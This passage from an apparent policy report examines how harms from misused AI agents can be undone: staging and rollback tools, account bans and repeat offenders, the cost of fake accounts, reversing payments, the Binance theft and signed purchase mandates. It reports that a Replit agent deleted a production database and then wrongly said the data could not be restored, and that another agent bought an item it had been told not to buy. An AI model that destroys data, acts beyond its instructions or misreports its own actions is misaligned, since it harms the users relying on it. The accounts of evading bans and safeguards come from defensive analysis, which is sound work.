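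*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses staging to check a task as a whole. In the paper's example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step looks normal, but together they could leak the key. Cordon tracks which results come from which sources, keeps file changes in a shadow copy and holds the message until it has checked the steps together. In a test, it caught all 45 risky workflows before they took effect, while methods based on existing defences caught 14. Rolling back local changes took about four milliseconds.

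Checking whole tasks could help against criminals who split an attack into harmless-looking pieces. But Cordon compares a task with the user's intent, the authority given to the agent and the operator's policy. A malicious user intends the harm, so comparing the task with that intent would not reveal it, and a provider would need a policy designed to detect it.

Staging also gives investigators more time, since holding an agent's outgoing actions for 24 hours adds 24 hours to the time to harm. For the three-hour attack and an exponential latency with a mean of 24 hours, the chance of stopping the attack would rise from 11% to 67%, provided that investigators can recognise it while its actions wait in the queue. Honest users would also have to wait a day, so a long hold is itself a prior restriction.

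These techniques are still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions, describes rollback as the rarest capability.

An available undo also does not guarantee recovery. Of the 129 errors that Dokme and colleagues selected, they had fixed 57 themselves, 15 were provably beyond repair, and the rest were uncertain. They then asked 12 models to continue from just after each error. The best model fully recovered in 16% of its attempts without help and in 27% with a repair plan. Even on the fixable errors in two of the three test environments, it recovered in only 54% of attempts with a plan. An estimate of ρ should therefore reflect what somebody is likely to recover in practice. These errors were also accidents in a simulation, with no opponent interfering with the repair.

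### Where undo stops

Most of these systems protect users from their own agents, and a criminal has no reason to install one. An undo helps against misuse only if someone other than the criminal controls it, such as the victim, an outside service or the provider. A provider that runs the agent on its own computers can roll them back, but that does not restore files the agent deleted on a victim's network.

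Patil and colleagues note that a sender can withdraw an email only for a short time, if at all. Once the recipient has read it, a correction may change what they believe, but it doesn't remove what they learned.

Outside services also limit what can be undone. Restoring a snapshot of the agent's computer cannot unsend a web request. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* gives the example of an agent that has started a rented cloud server. Restoring local files leaves the server running, so the software must also tell the cloud provider to shut it down. Similarly, whether a payment can be recalled depends on the bank and the type of transfer.

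The agent may not know what there is to undo. If a service carries out a request but the confirmation is lost, the agent cannot tell whether the action took effect. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this fault with two small open models. The models succeeded in 84% of trials when nothing went wrong, but recovered from a lost confirmation in only 47% of the cases they could otherwise handle. When they simply retried, they repeated an outside action, such as a charge, in 53% of trials.

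Whether a retry duplicated an action depended heavily on the outside service. Sah and colleagues also attached an identifying key to each request so that a service could recognise a repeat. On three tasks where the service checked the key, the agents always recovered and never duplicated an action. On five others, where nothing guarded against repeats, every retry caused a duplicate.

*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that outside services accept an identifier for an agent's whole task and be able to reverse everything done under it. Some changes would stay tentative until somebody confirmed them. A provider that discovered misuse could then give the services the identifier instead of a long list of actions. Attackers could defeat the scheme by removing the identifier, so services would have to refuse agents without one. Services would also have to decide how long to keep changes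 tentative, since an agent's task can run for hours.

Intruders can also attack the means of recovery. An agent that gains an administrator's powers may be able to delete the backups before it deletes the data. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly recommends read-only backups and logs that only allow additions, which preserve an older version that an agent cannot change or delete. These safeguards help only if the intruder cannot switch them off.

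A backup must also predate the harm. If a company keeps backups for 30 days and an agent began quietly altering its financial records 40 days ago, every backup contains false entries. A backup made after a break-in may also include the intruder's hidden user account, so restoring it would let the intruder back in. Restoring a clean copy discards the legitimate work done since it was made, and more is lost with each day of delay.

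*Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a rollback screen that marks the effects the software cannot reverse, so that users don't mistake a partial undo for a complete one.

### Do the labels depend on who is counting?

Whether an action is irreversible arguably depends on the system around it rather than on the action itself, because the same deletion is trivial with a backup and disastrous without one. Vanlightly recounts an incident in which an agent from the software company Replit deleted a user's production database and then advised that a rollback was impossible. The user, Jason Lemkin, tried one anyway and got the data back. The agent had misjudged whether its deletion could be undone because it was wrong about the system.

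Whether an action can be reversed depends partly on circumstances, such as whether the victim has backups. This is another reason to doubt Anthropic's figure of 0.8% for irreversible actions, since the model could not check every victim's backups. It also makes it harder to classify actions in advance. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) would do this by sorting them into compensable, partly compensable and non-compensable, and would require explicit authorisation for the last group. POLAR replaces the yes-or-no label with a graded score, which can show that an action is partly reversible but will still be wrong if it assumes the wrong circumstances.

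Whether a harm is reversible also depends on whose loss counts. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that installs a malicious update, after which the computer joins an attack on other machines. The owner can wipe the disk and recover fully, but that doesn't help the targets of the attack. The same issue arises with insurance. A fraud victim whose bank refunds the money has a ρ of 1, but the bank now bears the loss, so society as a whole has recovered nothing.

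Li and colleagues asked people to compare recovery plans for harms of this kind. Agreement was only slightly better than chance on 130 pairs of plans that two people each rated (a score of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Li and colleagues attribute this partly to differing views about whose interests come first. But the raters were choosing the better plan, not judging whether a harm was reversible, so the result does not show that people would disagree about whether a leaked secret is reversible.

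The objection succeeds against fixed labels for types of action, but it is weaker against ρ, which can be defined for a particular harm, at a stated time, for a stated group of people and with known safeguards in place. A provider rarely knows all of that, but it can work with a range. Suppose one analyst puts ρ at 0.2 and another at 0.8. For a slow scheme that the provider stops 95% of the time, b lies between 0.96 and 0.99, so their disagreement hardly matters. For an attack that it stops 10% of the time, b lies between 0.28 and 0.82.

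Labels therefore need the most care for fast harms. Treating a reversible action as irreversible may delay an honest user or require an extra approval, but treating an irreversible action as reversible can disable the protection altogether. When Mohammadi and colleagues gave Atomix the wrong label for email, it no longer held messages back, and 300 of the 500 it should have stopped went out.

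## What does an account ban stop, and what does it leave untouched?

Although closing an account does not undo what the agent has already done, a ban can have five useful effects, each with its own condition:

- It can interrupt a harm in progress, if the wrongdoer still needs the agent to finish.
- It can prevent the same user's next harm, if the user cannot regain access or regains it too late.
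- It can deter other people, if they hear of it, expect to be caught themselves and would lose something they value.
- It can yield evidence that improves detection, if the provider has kept records and later misuse resembles them.
- It can trigger warnings, if the provider can work out who is in danger and if they or the authorities can still act.

The investigation behind a ban produces more evidence and warnings than the ban itself. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had closed for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and found 13,873 separate actions in their records, according to Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks*. The analysts expect the software that attackers build around a model to become a better warning sign than any single prompt. Such findings help a provider recognise other attackers. But a ban also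 ends the provider's record of what the user does, so investigators sometimes have a reason to delay it, even though the user may harm more people in the meantime.

Deterrence is hard to observe because people who decide against misuse leave no trace of the decision. It is probably weak where a replacement account is easy to get.

### Interrupting a harm

In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account whose user was building a commercial platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf. The platform was still a pilot, and Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used its later stages on real targets. The ban came while the builder still needed Claude, although they may have been able to finish the platform with another model.

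The missile engineers in Yemen were less dependent on Claude. By the time Anthropic banned them, they had built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without it. No ban could disable that toolkit or the surveillance platform in Mali.

A thief can also depend only partly on the agent. Suppose the agent has copied 60% of a database when the provider closes the account, and the thief can copy a quarter of the remainder by hand. The ban then protects three quarters of the remaining 40%, or 30% of the records.

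### Repeated bans

Preventing the next harm depends on how quickly a banned user returns. Suppose a user works for d days before the provider detects and bans them, then needs r days to regain access, and repeats this indefinitely. Each cycle lasts d + r days, so:

Share of time active = d ÷ (d + r)

Here d includes the provider's latency and any time before the first visible sign of misuse, and r is the re-entry time. If d is 30 days and r is 3 days, the user is active for 30 of every 33 days, or 91% of the time.

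| Situation | d (days) | r (days) | Share of time active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 3 | 91% |
| Detection twice as fast | 15 | 3 | 83% |
| Detection ten times as fast | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| Re-entry ten times as slow | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| Both ten times better | 3 | 30 | 9% |

Better classifiers, longer record retention and more investigators reduce d. Identity checks, blocks on new registrations and limits on how many accounts can share a phone number increase r. Cooperation between companies can do both, since a tip from one company helps another detect the user sooner and leaves the user with fewer services to move to.

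The share of time a returning user is inactive depends only on the ratio of re-entry time to detection time. To keep the user inactive 90% of the time, re-entry must take nine times as long as detection. If the user gets back in after three days, the provider would have to detect them within eight hours. If detection takes 30 days, the provider would have to keep them out for 270 days.

The model also shows why the number of bans is a poor measure of success. At the starting point, the provider bans the same person about 11 times a year. If detection becomes ten times as fast, it bans that person about 61 times a year, and they are still active half the time. Anthropic's figure of 11.4 million bans in half a year counts accounts, and the number of people behind them may be much smaller.

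How much a ban delays a project depends on whether the user keeps their work. If a project needs 90 days of an agent's help, d is 30 and r is 3, the user is banned twice and finishes after 96 days, six days late. If each ban also destroyed all the work so far, the project would never get past 30 days of progress. Serious operators tend to keep their work. A Chinese-speaking espionage group that Anthropic investigated saved its target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions between sessions. Anyone with a local copy of such files can resume from a new account.

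### Users who came back

In May 2026, one of Anthropic's safety filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, planned for a military institute, would have altered the chikungunya virus to study how it spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a relay platform, a service that passes its customers' requests on to AI models. The platform served dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Anthropic does not claim that these scientists intended harm, since the same work could lead to better vaccines.

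Anthropic banned every account it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed other AI companies and governments. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was developing the platform from ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities, while its customers still reached Claude through other companies' services. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped edit its written results.

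The filter had a more lasting effect than the ban because it applied to dangerous requests from any account and still worked after the operator returned. The operator responded by sending biology questions to models with looser rules, which one company's filter could not prevent.

Banned operators can return quickly. Operators whom Anthropic links to the Chinese company Alibaba used Claude's answers and reasoning to train Alibaba's own models, a practice called distillation. At the campaign's peak, they made nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. After Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators quickly moved their traffic to a second pool.

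The second pool already existed, so r was close to zero, and detecting the first pool sooner would have gained little unless Anthropic had also found the second. A ban also could not recall the outputs already copied. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a similar operation against OpenAI's models, with the earliest activity in the first week of July.

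Restrictions affected another company's distillation campaign more than bans did. Researchers at Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, but gave up after its safeguards degraded the results. They switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

### Stolen keys

A wrongdoer may not need an account. Software connects to a model with an API key, a secret code that identifies the paying customer. In the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking activist, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029, ran a month-long campaign entirely on keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. The activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. Separately, criminals used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

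Stolen keys make both detection time and re-entry time in the model worse for the provider. The misuse takes longer to detect because it is mixed with an honest customer's traffic and appears under that customer's name. A thief who holds other keys can return almost immediately. Cancelling a key also interrupts the honest customer's service until they replace it.

When someone misuses a stolen key, warning its owner can achieve more than a ban. The owner can find out how the key leaked, close the gap and check what else the thief took. If the provider cancels the key without explaining why, the owner may expose the replacement in the same way.

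### What a new account costs

Many online services verify a new user by sending a code to a phone number, and sellers offer these verifications in bulk. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025. A verification cost $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo identification. It cost $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. The index behind these figures, which *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced, covers more than 500 platforms in 197 countries.

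Purchased verifications sometimes fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and more than 90% of the time with another. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each successful American verification costs an average of about $1.24 from the first seller and at most $0.29 from the second.

Hiring a person costs more. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) analysed job offers on an online marketplace. Median pay was $13 per worker in eight offers involving account fraud, and $60 an hour in four seeking an identity proxy. The samples are tiny, but they suggest the cost of defeating a check that requires a real person and not only a phone number.

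The table applies these prices to a user who needs 11 new accounts a year, as in the starting case above, and to an operation that needs a pool of 5,000.

| Route to a new account | Price each | 11 accounts | 5,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| American phone verification | $0.26 | $2.86 | $1,300 |
| Japanese phone verification | $4.93 | $54 | $24,650 |
| Hired person | $13 | $143 | $65,000 |

These figures are rough because the prices come from other kinds of platform and leave out payment cards and other expenses. Even so, the cost of replacement accounts would be small for a thief who expects to steal thousands of dollars, or for a large company that wants 5,000 accounts. The cost matters more to people who need many accounts and earn little from each.

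Providers can also overestimate what fake accounts cost. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, show that an attacker pays less per account when several accounts share one resource, such as a phone number. In the simplest version of their model, a number costs K and supports up to m accounts, and each account has a further cost c of its own. For g accounts:

Total cost = K × (g ÷ m, rounded up) + g × c

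Suppose a phone number costs $5 and can verify five accounts, and each account costs another $0.50. A provider that assumes one number per account would expect 100 accounts to cost an attacker $550, but the attacker needs only 20 numbers and pays $150. Using published prices for phone verification, Maleki and colleagues found that this assumption overstated the cost per account by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3.

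The proposed remedy is to limit how many accounts can share a phone number. If each number can verify only one account, the attacker in the example has to pay the full $550, while an honest person who wants one account still pays $5.50. Making phone numbers more expensive would raise the price for both. However, a strict limit would burden families and small offices that share a phone.

### Making return harder

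Identity checks make a banned user take longer to return, because a passport and a face are harder to replace than a phone number. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* asks for a physical government-issued photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and estimates that the process usually takes less than five minutes. The company can require this check when it sees signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail.

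Checking ID only when an account looks suspicious spares most honest users. When Anthropic changed its privacy policy in June 2026, a spokesperson said the new ID requirement applied to a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). Such a late check mainly makes it harder for a user to get another account.

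Some of the people an account ban excludes may have done nothing harmful. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports complaints from users who lost access immediately after submitting a Russian passport. One said he lived in New Zealand, where Claude is available, and had paid for his subscription two days earlier. These claims come from the users themselves, and Anthropic had not commented on them. The company's published policy restricted access by location and did not mention citizenship.

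Determined groups can get past identity checks too. One criminal group that Anthropic investigated had built up a stock of verified accounts on exchanges and marketplaces. These checks make it harder and slower for banned users to return, but don't rule it out.

A provider can deal with spare accounts by banning every account it can link to an organisation. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian team that was writing software for attack drones. The team had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work, so banning only the offending account would have left it eight ways to continue. If the provider bans all nine, re-entry takes as long as obtaining a new account, rather than logging in to an existing one.

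This approach requires good evidence about who controls what, and mistakes can cut off colleagues who had no part in the misuse. Anthropic has also widened its ownership rules. Since 12 November 2026, overseas companies controlled from unsupported countries have been ineligible for Claude, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*.

Companies can also share what they find. OpenAI told Anthropic about repeat offenders on its own platform, and Anthropic then discovered a Claude user who was mass-producing political posts for fake grassroots campaigns in Kenya. Without such tips, a person banned by one company can continue at another. In 2025 OpenAI also reported that a probably Russian influence operation had returned to ChatGPT and used it to write prompts that appeared to be meant for other companies' video models. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped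 an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that, in a later case, OpenAI combined its bans on a Cambodian scam network with a block on new registrations.

### Users who give up

These cases make bans look weaker than they probably are. Anthropic chose them as its most notable and novel, and an opportunist who loses an account and never returns is unlikely to appear in a case study. Even small operations sometimes come back, as the Kenyan operator did, but nobody outside the companies can tell how often this happens.

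Suppose 100 people would each misuse an agent every day for a year if nobody stopped them, for a total of 36,500 days of misuse. The provider bans each account after 30 days of misuse. Ninety people give up after their first ban, and the other ten return three days after every ban. The ninety account for 2,700 days of misuse and the ten for about 3,320. Bans therefore prevent 84% of the misuse, even though they hardly slow the ten who return.

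Bans prevent a smaller share of the harm if the persistent users are also the most dangerous. If each of the ten persistent users does ten times as much harm per day as one of the others, the same bans prevent only 48% of the total harm, even though they stop nearly all the abusers for good.

### Misuse that providers cannot see

Some business customers have zero-retention agreements, which means the provider does not keep their requests and answers. This protects confidential work, but investigators then have no history to examine. The life-science platform used such a service, and Anthropic now considers some data retention necessary for safe access to advanced biological capabilities.

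Resellers hide the people behind the requests, whose combined traffic can look to the provider like the work of one user. One relay that Anthropic found served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Banning a reseller cuts off all its customers, many of whom may be harmless. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 research papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, so a provider may have nobody to hold responsible.

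Banned users who return through a reseller often get a worse product. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 connections at three resellers, and 11 failed a check of whether they supplied the advertised model. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relay services that offered newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Answers differed measurably from the official ones at seven of the ten cheap services and two of the ten others. Four relays also returned instructions for the user's software to run tools that the researchers had told the model not to use, though none did so when the researchers repeated the test. A criminal who depends on a relay for a long series of precise steps may therefore keep access but have less capability.

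An account ban can't stop someone from using a freely downloadable model, which runs on the user's own computer without an account. In one case Anthropic investigated, a Chinese developer of targeting software had already connected such a model to the software while still using Claude. Banning a user like this removes only the advantage of the better model.

The model of repeated bans can include this by adding e, the effectiveness of the substitute compared with the banned agent:

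Average effectiveness = (d + e × r) ÷ (d + r)

If d and r are both 30 days and the user has no substitute, the user's average effectiveness is 50%. If a downloadable model is 60% as effective for the task, the average rises to 80%. Even a permanent ban could not reduce the user's effectiveness below 60%.

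## Can money moved by an agent be recovered?

Whether money moved by an agent can be recovered depends on the payment system. If an agent spends $2,000 using a stolen card number, the cardholder usually has months to dispute the charge. If it sends the same amount in bitcoin, no bank or company can reverse the transfer. The agent may take a few seconds to order either payment.

### What each payment system allows

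A payment is final when the payer's side can no longer take it back without the recipient's cooperation. The table shows typical arrangements, mostly American.

| Payment | Time to finality | Who can reverse it | Window | Who usually bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card | Bank approves in seconds, but the charge stays open to dispute | Cardholder's bank | About 120 days | Merchant or card issuer |
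| Bank debit | Settles within about two business days, but stays open to return | Payer's bank | 60 days for unauthorised consumer debits, two banking days for businesses | The company that collected the money, or its bank |
| Wire | Usually the same day | Recipient's bank, if it cooperates | None guaranteed | Sender, if tricked into ordering it |
| Instant payment | Seconds | Recipient's bank, if it cooperates | None guaranteed | Sender, unless the law makes banks pay |
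| Cryptocurrency | Minutes to about an hour | Nobody, though some token issuers and exchanges can freeze funds | Until the thief moves the funds out of their reach | Owner |

The recipient of a card payment or a debit pulls the money from the payer's account, so the rules give the payer time to object. A wire or an instant payment is sent by the payer's own bank, on an instruction the bank has accepted as genuine, and recipients rely on being able to keep the money.

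Recovery also depends on whether the payer consented. American law generally limits a consumer's loss from an unauthorised electronic transfer to $50 if they report it promptly. But if a criminal tricks someone into sending the money, the payment usually counts as authorised and the limit doesn't apply.

Thieves can also move value from a reversible system into an irreversible one. An agent with a stolen card number could buy gift cards and exchange the codes for cryptocurrency. The cardholder can still dispute the purchase, but by then the thief has the cryptocurrency, and any refund comes from the shop.

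### Following a stolen transfer

Suppose a criminal tricks a company into wiring $100,000 to an account held by a money mule, someone who receives stolen money and passes it on. Within an hour, the mule splits the money among five accounts at other banks. The holders of those accounts withdraw some in cash and convert the rest into cryptocurrency.

When the company notices, it asks its bank to recall the wire. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* advises victims to also request a letter of indemnity, which protects the recipient's bank if returning the money was a mistake. But the recipient's bank can freeze only what is still in the mule's account. To recover the rest, someone has to find the next five banks and contact each one.

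Whether investigators catch up with the money depends on how quickly each bank responds. Suppose they start five hours after the theft, the money stays in each account for three hours, and each bank takes one hour to identify the account and freeze it. They reach the third account at hour eight, an hour before the money leaves it. If each bank takes three hours instead, they stay five hours behind however many accounts they trace. If the thief withdraws the money as cash from the second account at hour six, investigators are too late even when each bank takes only one hour.

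The FBI's Recovery Asset Team, which asks banks to freeze stolen transfers, follows money to a second account when it has the details. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), criminals who take over a bank account may send 50 or more payments at once to different accounts at several banks. Investigators then have to make dozens of freeze requests before the money moves again.

Freezing an account can help later victims. In March 2025, a Missouri home buyer wired more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. The team had the account frozen and learned that its owner was also a scam victim, whom the criminals had told to send $1 million to Hong Kong. The team then sent a second request there. In April, an Oregon city government wired more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the recipient's bank questioned the payment, and the city's bank recalled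 it.

### What the recovery figures measure

The FBI reports that its team froze 58% of the money it pursued in 2025. The international row below is the total minus domestic losses.

| Cases | Number | Amount at stake | Frozen | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 3,574 | $833 million | $507 million | 61% |
| International | 326 | $331 million | $172 million | 52% |
| All | 3,900 | $1,164 million | $679 million | 58% |

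These cases are a small and unusual selection. The FBI received more than a million complaints that year, and the team pursued about 0.4% of them. The average amount at stake in the cases it pursued was about $298,000, compared with an average loss of $20,699 across all complaints.

The selection also favours cases that someone reported quickly and completely. The FBI's *International Kill Chain Process* accepts only complaints that meet set thresholds. ALTA's *Hit by Wire Transfer Fraud?* (2019), from a trade association for the American title insurance industry, listed the thresholds at the time as an international wire of at least $50,000, sent within the past 72 hours, for which the bank had already started a recall. If a victim noticed the fraud only after a week, the case would not have entered the statistics, even as a failed recovery.

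The frozen money was only 3.3% of the $20.9 billion in total reported losses. That figure probably understates recovery, since banks also retrieve money without the FBI's help. Neither percentage is the chance that an ordinary victim gets their money back.

Freezing money is also only the first step towards returning it. FinCEN (2026), the US Treasury's financial crime unit, works with foreign governments to stop stolen transfers. Between 20 January 2025 and mid-April 2026, it helped to stop $268.2 million and recover $157.3 million, equal to 59% of the amount stopped. If the same proportion applied to the FBI's international cases, victims would get back about 30% of the amount at stake. This estimate is rough because the two sets of cases differ and some claims take longer than others.

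FinCEN is most likely to succeed in recovering money if the victim reports the transfer to law enforcement within 72 hours. A delay within that window can still lose the money, because a mule can empty an account in the first hour. The recoverable share of a payment, called ρ earlier, depends on what the recipient has done with the money.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, and North Korea denied responsibility. After months of preparation, the hackers made the first transfers in minutes.

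The Binance hack began in June, when an engineer who wanted to install an AI coding tool clicked a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered version of Homebrew, a program that installs other software. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. But the hackers had already learned who worked on its wallets, the systems that hold its cryptocurrency. In September, they invited a second engineer to fake job interviews and sent an "assignment" that contained malicious code.

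*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that on 20 October the hackers used the second engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over two more employees' machines. Nine days later, they logged in to one of those machines, used credentials from the other and ran the script that started the theft.

| Sign that Binance could have noticed | Time left before the first transfers |
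|---|---|
| Tampered software, June | Four to five months |
| Malicious job assignment, September | One to two months |
| Takeover of two more computers, 20 October | Nine days |
| Final login, 29 October, from 17:15 UTC | At most 2 hours 50 minutes |
| Alert about large transfers | None |

Between 20:05 and 20:09, five wallets sent out 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP. Binance began investigating after an internal alert about large transfers, which came too late to save the first coins. The response was also slow. According to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026), suspending withdrawals did not stop every transfer, and Binance had to devise new procedures to cancel the hackers' authorisations. The last theft came at 23:56, nearly four hours after the first. If Binance had already had a tested way to cancel those authorisations,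 it might have saved some of the later coins, even without better detection.

The thieves then quickly hid the money. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the tracing firm Elliptic counted about 12,000 wallets and 40,000 transactions within days, with funds moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds. Elliptic's co-founder thought ordinary automation under human supervision was more likely than an AI agent. The AI tool in this case belonged to the victim and helped with the break-in.

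Cryptocurrency transfers are public, so investigators can follow them in real time. But stopping them requires a token issuer or exchange with the power to freeze funds, and several platforms said they could not block anyone's transactions. By 12 November, companies and the US government had frozen more than $2.7 billion, or about 43% of what the hackers took. Associated Press' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency* (2026) reports that the government had court authority to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of this, or about 19% of the stolen money. In such cases, a judge normally decides who has a legitimate claim.

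Even a successful freeze may not cost the original thieves anything. Michael Barnhart, a researcher who tracks North Korean hackers, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly hands stolen funds to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. The launderers then bear the risk of a freeze.

### Reimbursement moves the loss

Binance's customers lost nothing, even though the unfrozen billions had not been recovered. Two days after the theft, the exchange said it held enough of the same currencies to cover 90% of the missing assets and promised full repayment, according to ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance* (2026). Law360's *FBI Seizes $1.2B In Crypto Tied To Binance Heist* reports that it had replaced everything by 12 November.

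Like the bank refund described earlier, such reimbursement shifts the loss to someone else without recovering anything from the criminal. A successful card dispute often does the same. If a thief's agent buys a laptop with a stolen card number, a successful dispute gets the cardholder's money back at the shop's expense, and the thief keeps the laptop.

Since 7 October 2024, the UK has required banks to reimburse many victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending a bank transfer. Initially, the sending and receiving banks split the cost equally, up to £85,000 per claim. Reimbursement protects people who could not afford the loss and gives both banks a financial reason to prevent further fraud, but it doesn't make the transfer any easier to reverse.

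An AI provider that counts reimbursed payments as undone would therefore underestimate the harm, because the criminal can spend the proceeds on more attacks.

### Holding a payment to gain time

Since 30 October 2024, UK banks have also been able to delay a payment when they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. Banks must normally credit the recipient's account by the end of the next business day, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024*, though most British transfers arrive within seconds.

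According to FIN's *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (2024), a bank that finds grounds for suspicion by the end of the first business day after a payment order can hold the payment for up to three more business days. If a customer orders a transfer on Monday, the bank has until the end of Tuesday to find grounds for suspicion and until the end of Friday to decide whether to send the money. It may hold the payment only for as long as it needs to make that decision.

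As with an agent's queued actions, a hold adds its own length to T. Suppose stolen money stays within reach for two hours on average after it leaves the payer's account, and the bank needs an average of 24 hours to recognise the fraud and act. If both times are exponential and the bank holds the payment for h hours first, then:

Chance of stopping the theft = 1 − (24 ÷ 26) × e^(−h ÷ 24)

| Hold | Chance of stopping the theft |
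|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| 24 hours | 66% |
| 72 hours | 95% |

These chances apply only to payments that the bank suspects before sending them. An instant payment that raises no suspicion leaves at once, and the bank can no longer delay it.

The bank also has to investigate during a hold and explain what it has found, because a customer who does not know that they are being scammed may confirm the payment when the hold ends. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people who were losing money to fake cryptocurrency investments, and 78% of them did not know that it was a scam.

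Holding suspicious payments also delays honest customers. Suppose one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, and a bank's system holds 80% of fraudulent payments and 0.1% of honest ones. Out of a million payments, it would hold 80 fraudulent ones and about 1,000 honest ones, or more than 12 honest payments for every fraudulent one. Even a one-day delay may matter to someone completing a house purchase. Linklaters' *UK plans to slow down payments where fraud is suspected* says the draft rules would require banks to explain a delay and cover any interest or charges it caused.

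The effect of British banks' power to delay payments is hard to isolate. *Authorised Push Payment Fraud* (2024), a consultation by the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, points out that banks may delay payments but don't have to. Mandatory reimbursement also began just over three weeks before the new power, so if fraud fell afterwards, banks' new liability might explain the fall just as well as the delays.

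Other countries intervene at different points in the payment. Brazil's instant payment system, Pix, lets the recipient's bank hold suspicious money for up to 72 hours, so the payer's transfer goes through but a money mule cannot immediately pass it on. In Singapore, police can order banks to restrict a likely scam victim's account for up to 30 days at first, even if the victim insists on paying. This is close to forbidding the payment, but it applies only to one person and for a limited time.

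### Agents that buy and pay

A spending cap can slow a theft before anyone recognises it. Suppose a thief gains control of an agent that can spend from an account holding $20,000. Without a cap, the agent could empty the account in minutes. A cap of $200 a day would stretch that to 100 days, and if the bank stopped the spending after five days, the loss would be $1,000.

The cap must be outside the thief's control. The bank, card issuer or payment service should enforce it and require a separate check before anyone raises it, because a limit in the agent's instructions gives little protection if the thief can rewrite them. A thief who controls 100 such accounts can still take $100,000 in those five days, which is a reason to look for payments to the same recipients across accounts. The cap also blocks an honest user's $900 flight purchase until the user approves an exception.

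Caps limit how much money an agent can move, but they cannot show what the account holder wanted. In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway. When the user approved access to the shop weeks earlier, the agent's software received an access token, a piece of data that the shop accepts as proof of permission. The token still works, and the shop cannot see the new instruction.

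Luitel's example is an agent's mistake, but a criminal can exploit the same gap. If a thief hijacks the agent, the shop receives a valid token and can't tell that the owner never requested the purchase. If the thief has copied the token, closing the agent's account may not help, because the token can keep working until it expires or the shop cancels it. The provider therefore has to make sure somebody cancels the permissions along with the account.

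Signed purchase mandates are meant to close this gap. The user approves a specific task and its limits, such as one shirt for at most $30, and software signs the record so that others can detect any change. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, creates such records. Luitel would have the shop check the signed limits at the moment of purchase and refuse anything outside them, even when the token is valid. A short-lived reference number would link the records of the agent's provider, the shop and the payment service. This check restricts the agent in advance, but the user has chosen the restriction and it does not block the approved purchase.

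How much a mandate helps depends on who the criminal is:

- A thief who has only a stolen token cannot produce the owner's signature, so a shop that checks mandates would refuse the purchase.
- A thief who has also taken over the device or account that signs mandates can approve the purchase.
- A customer who orders something and then falsely denies it faces better evidence, which helps the shop contest the dispute.
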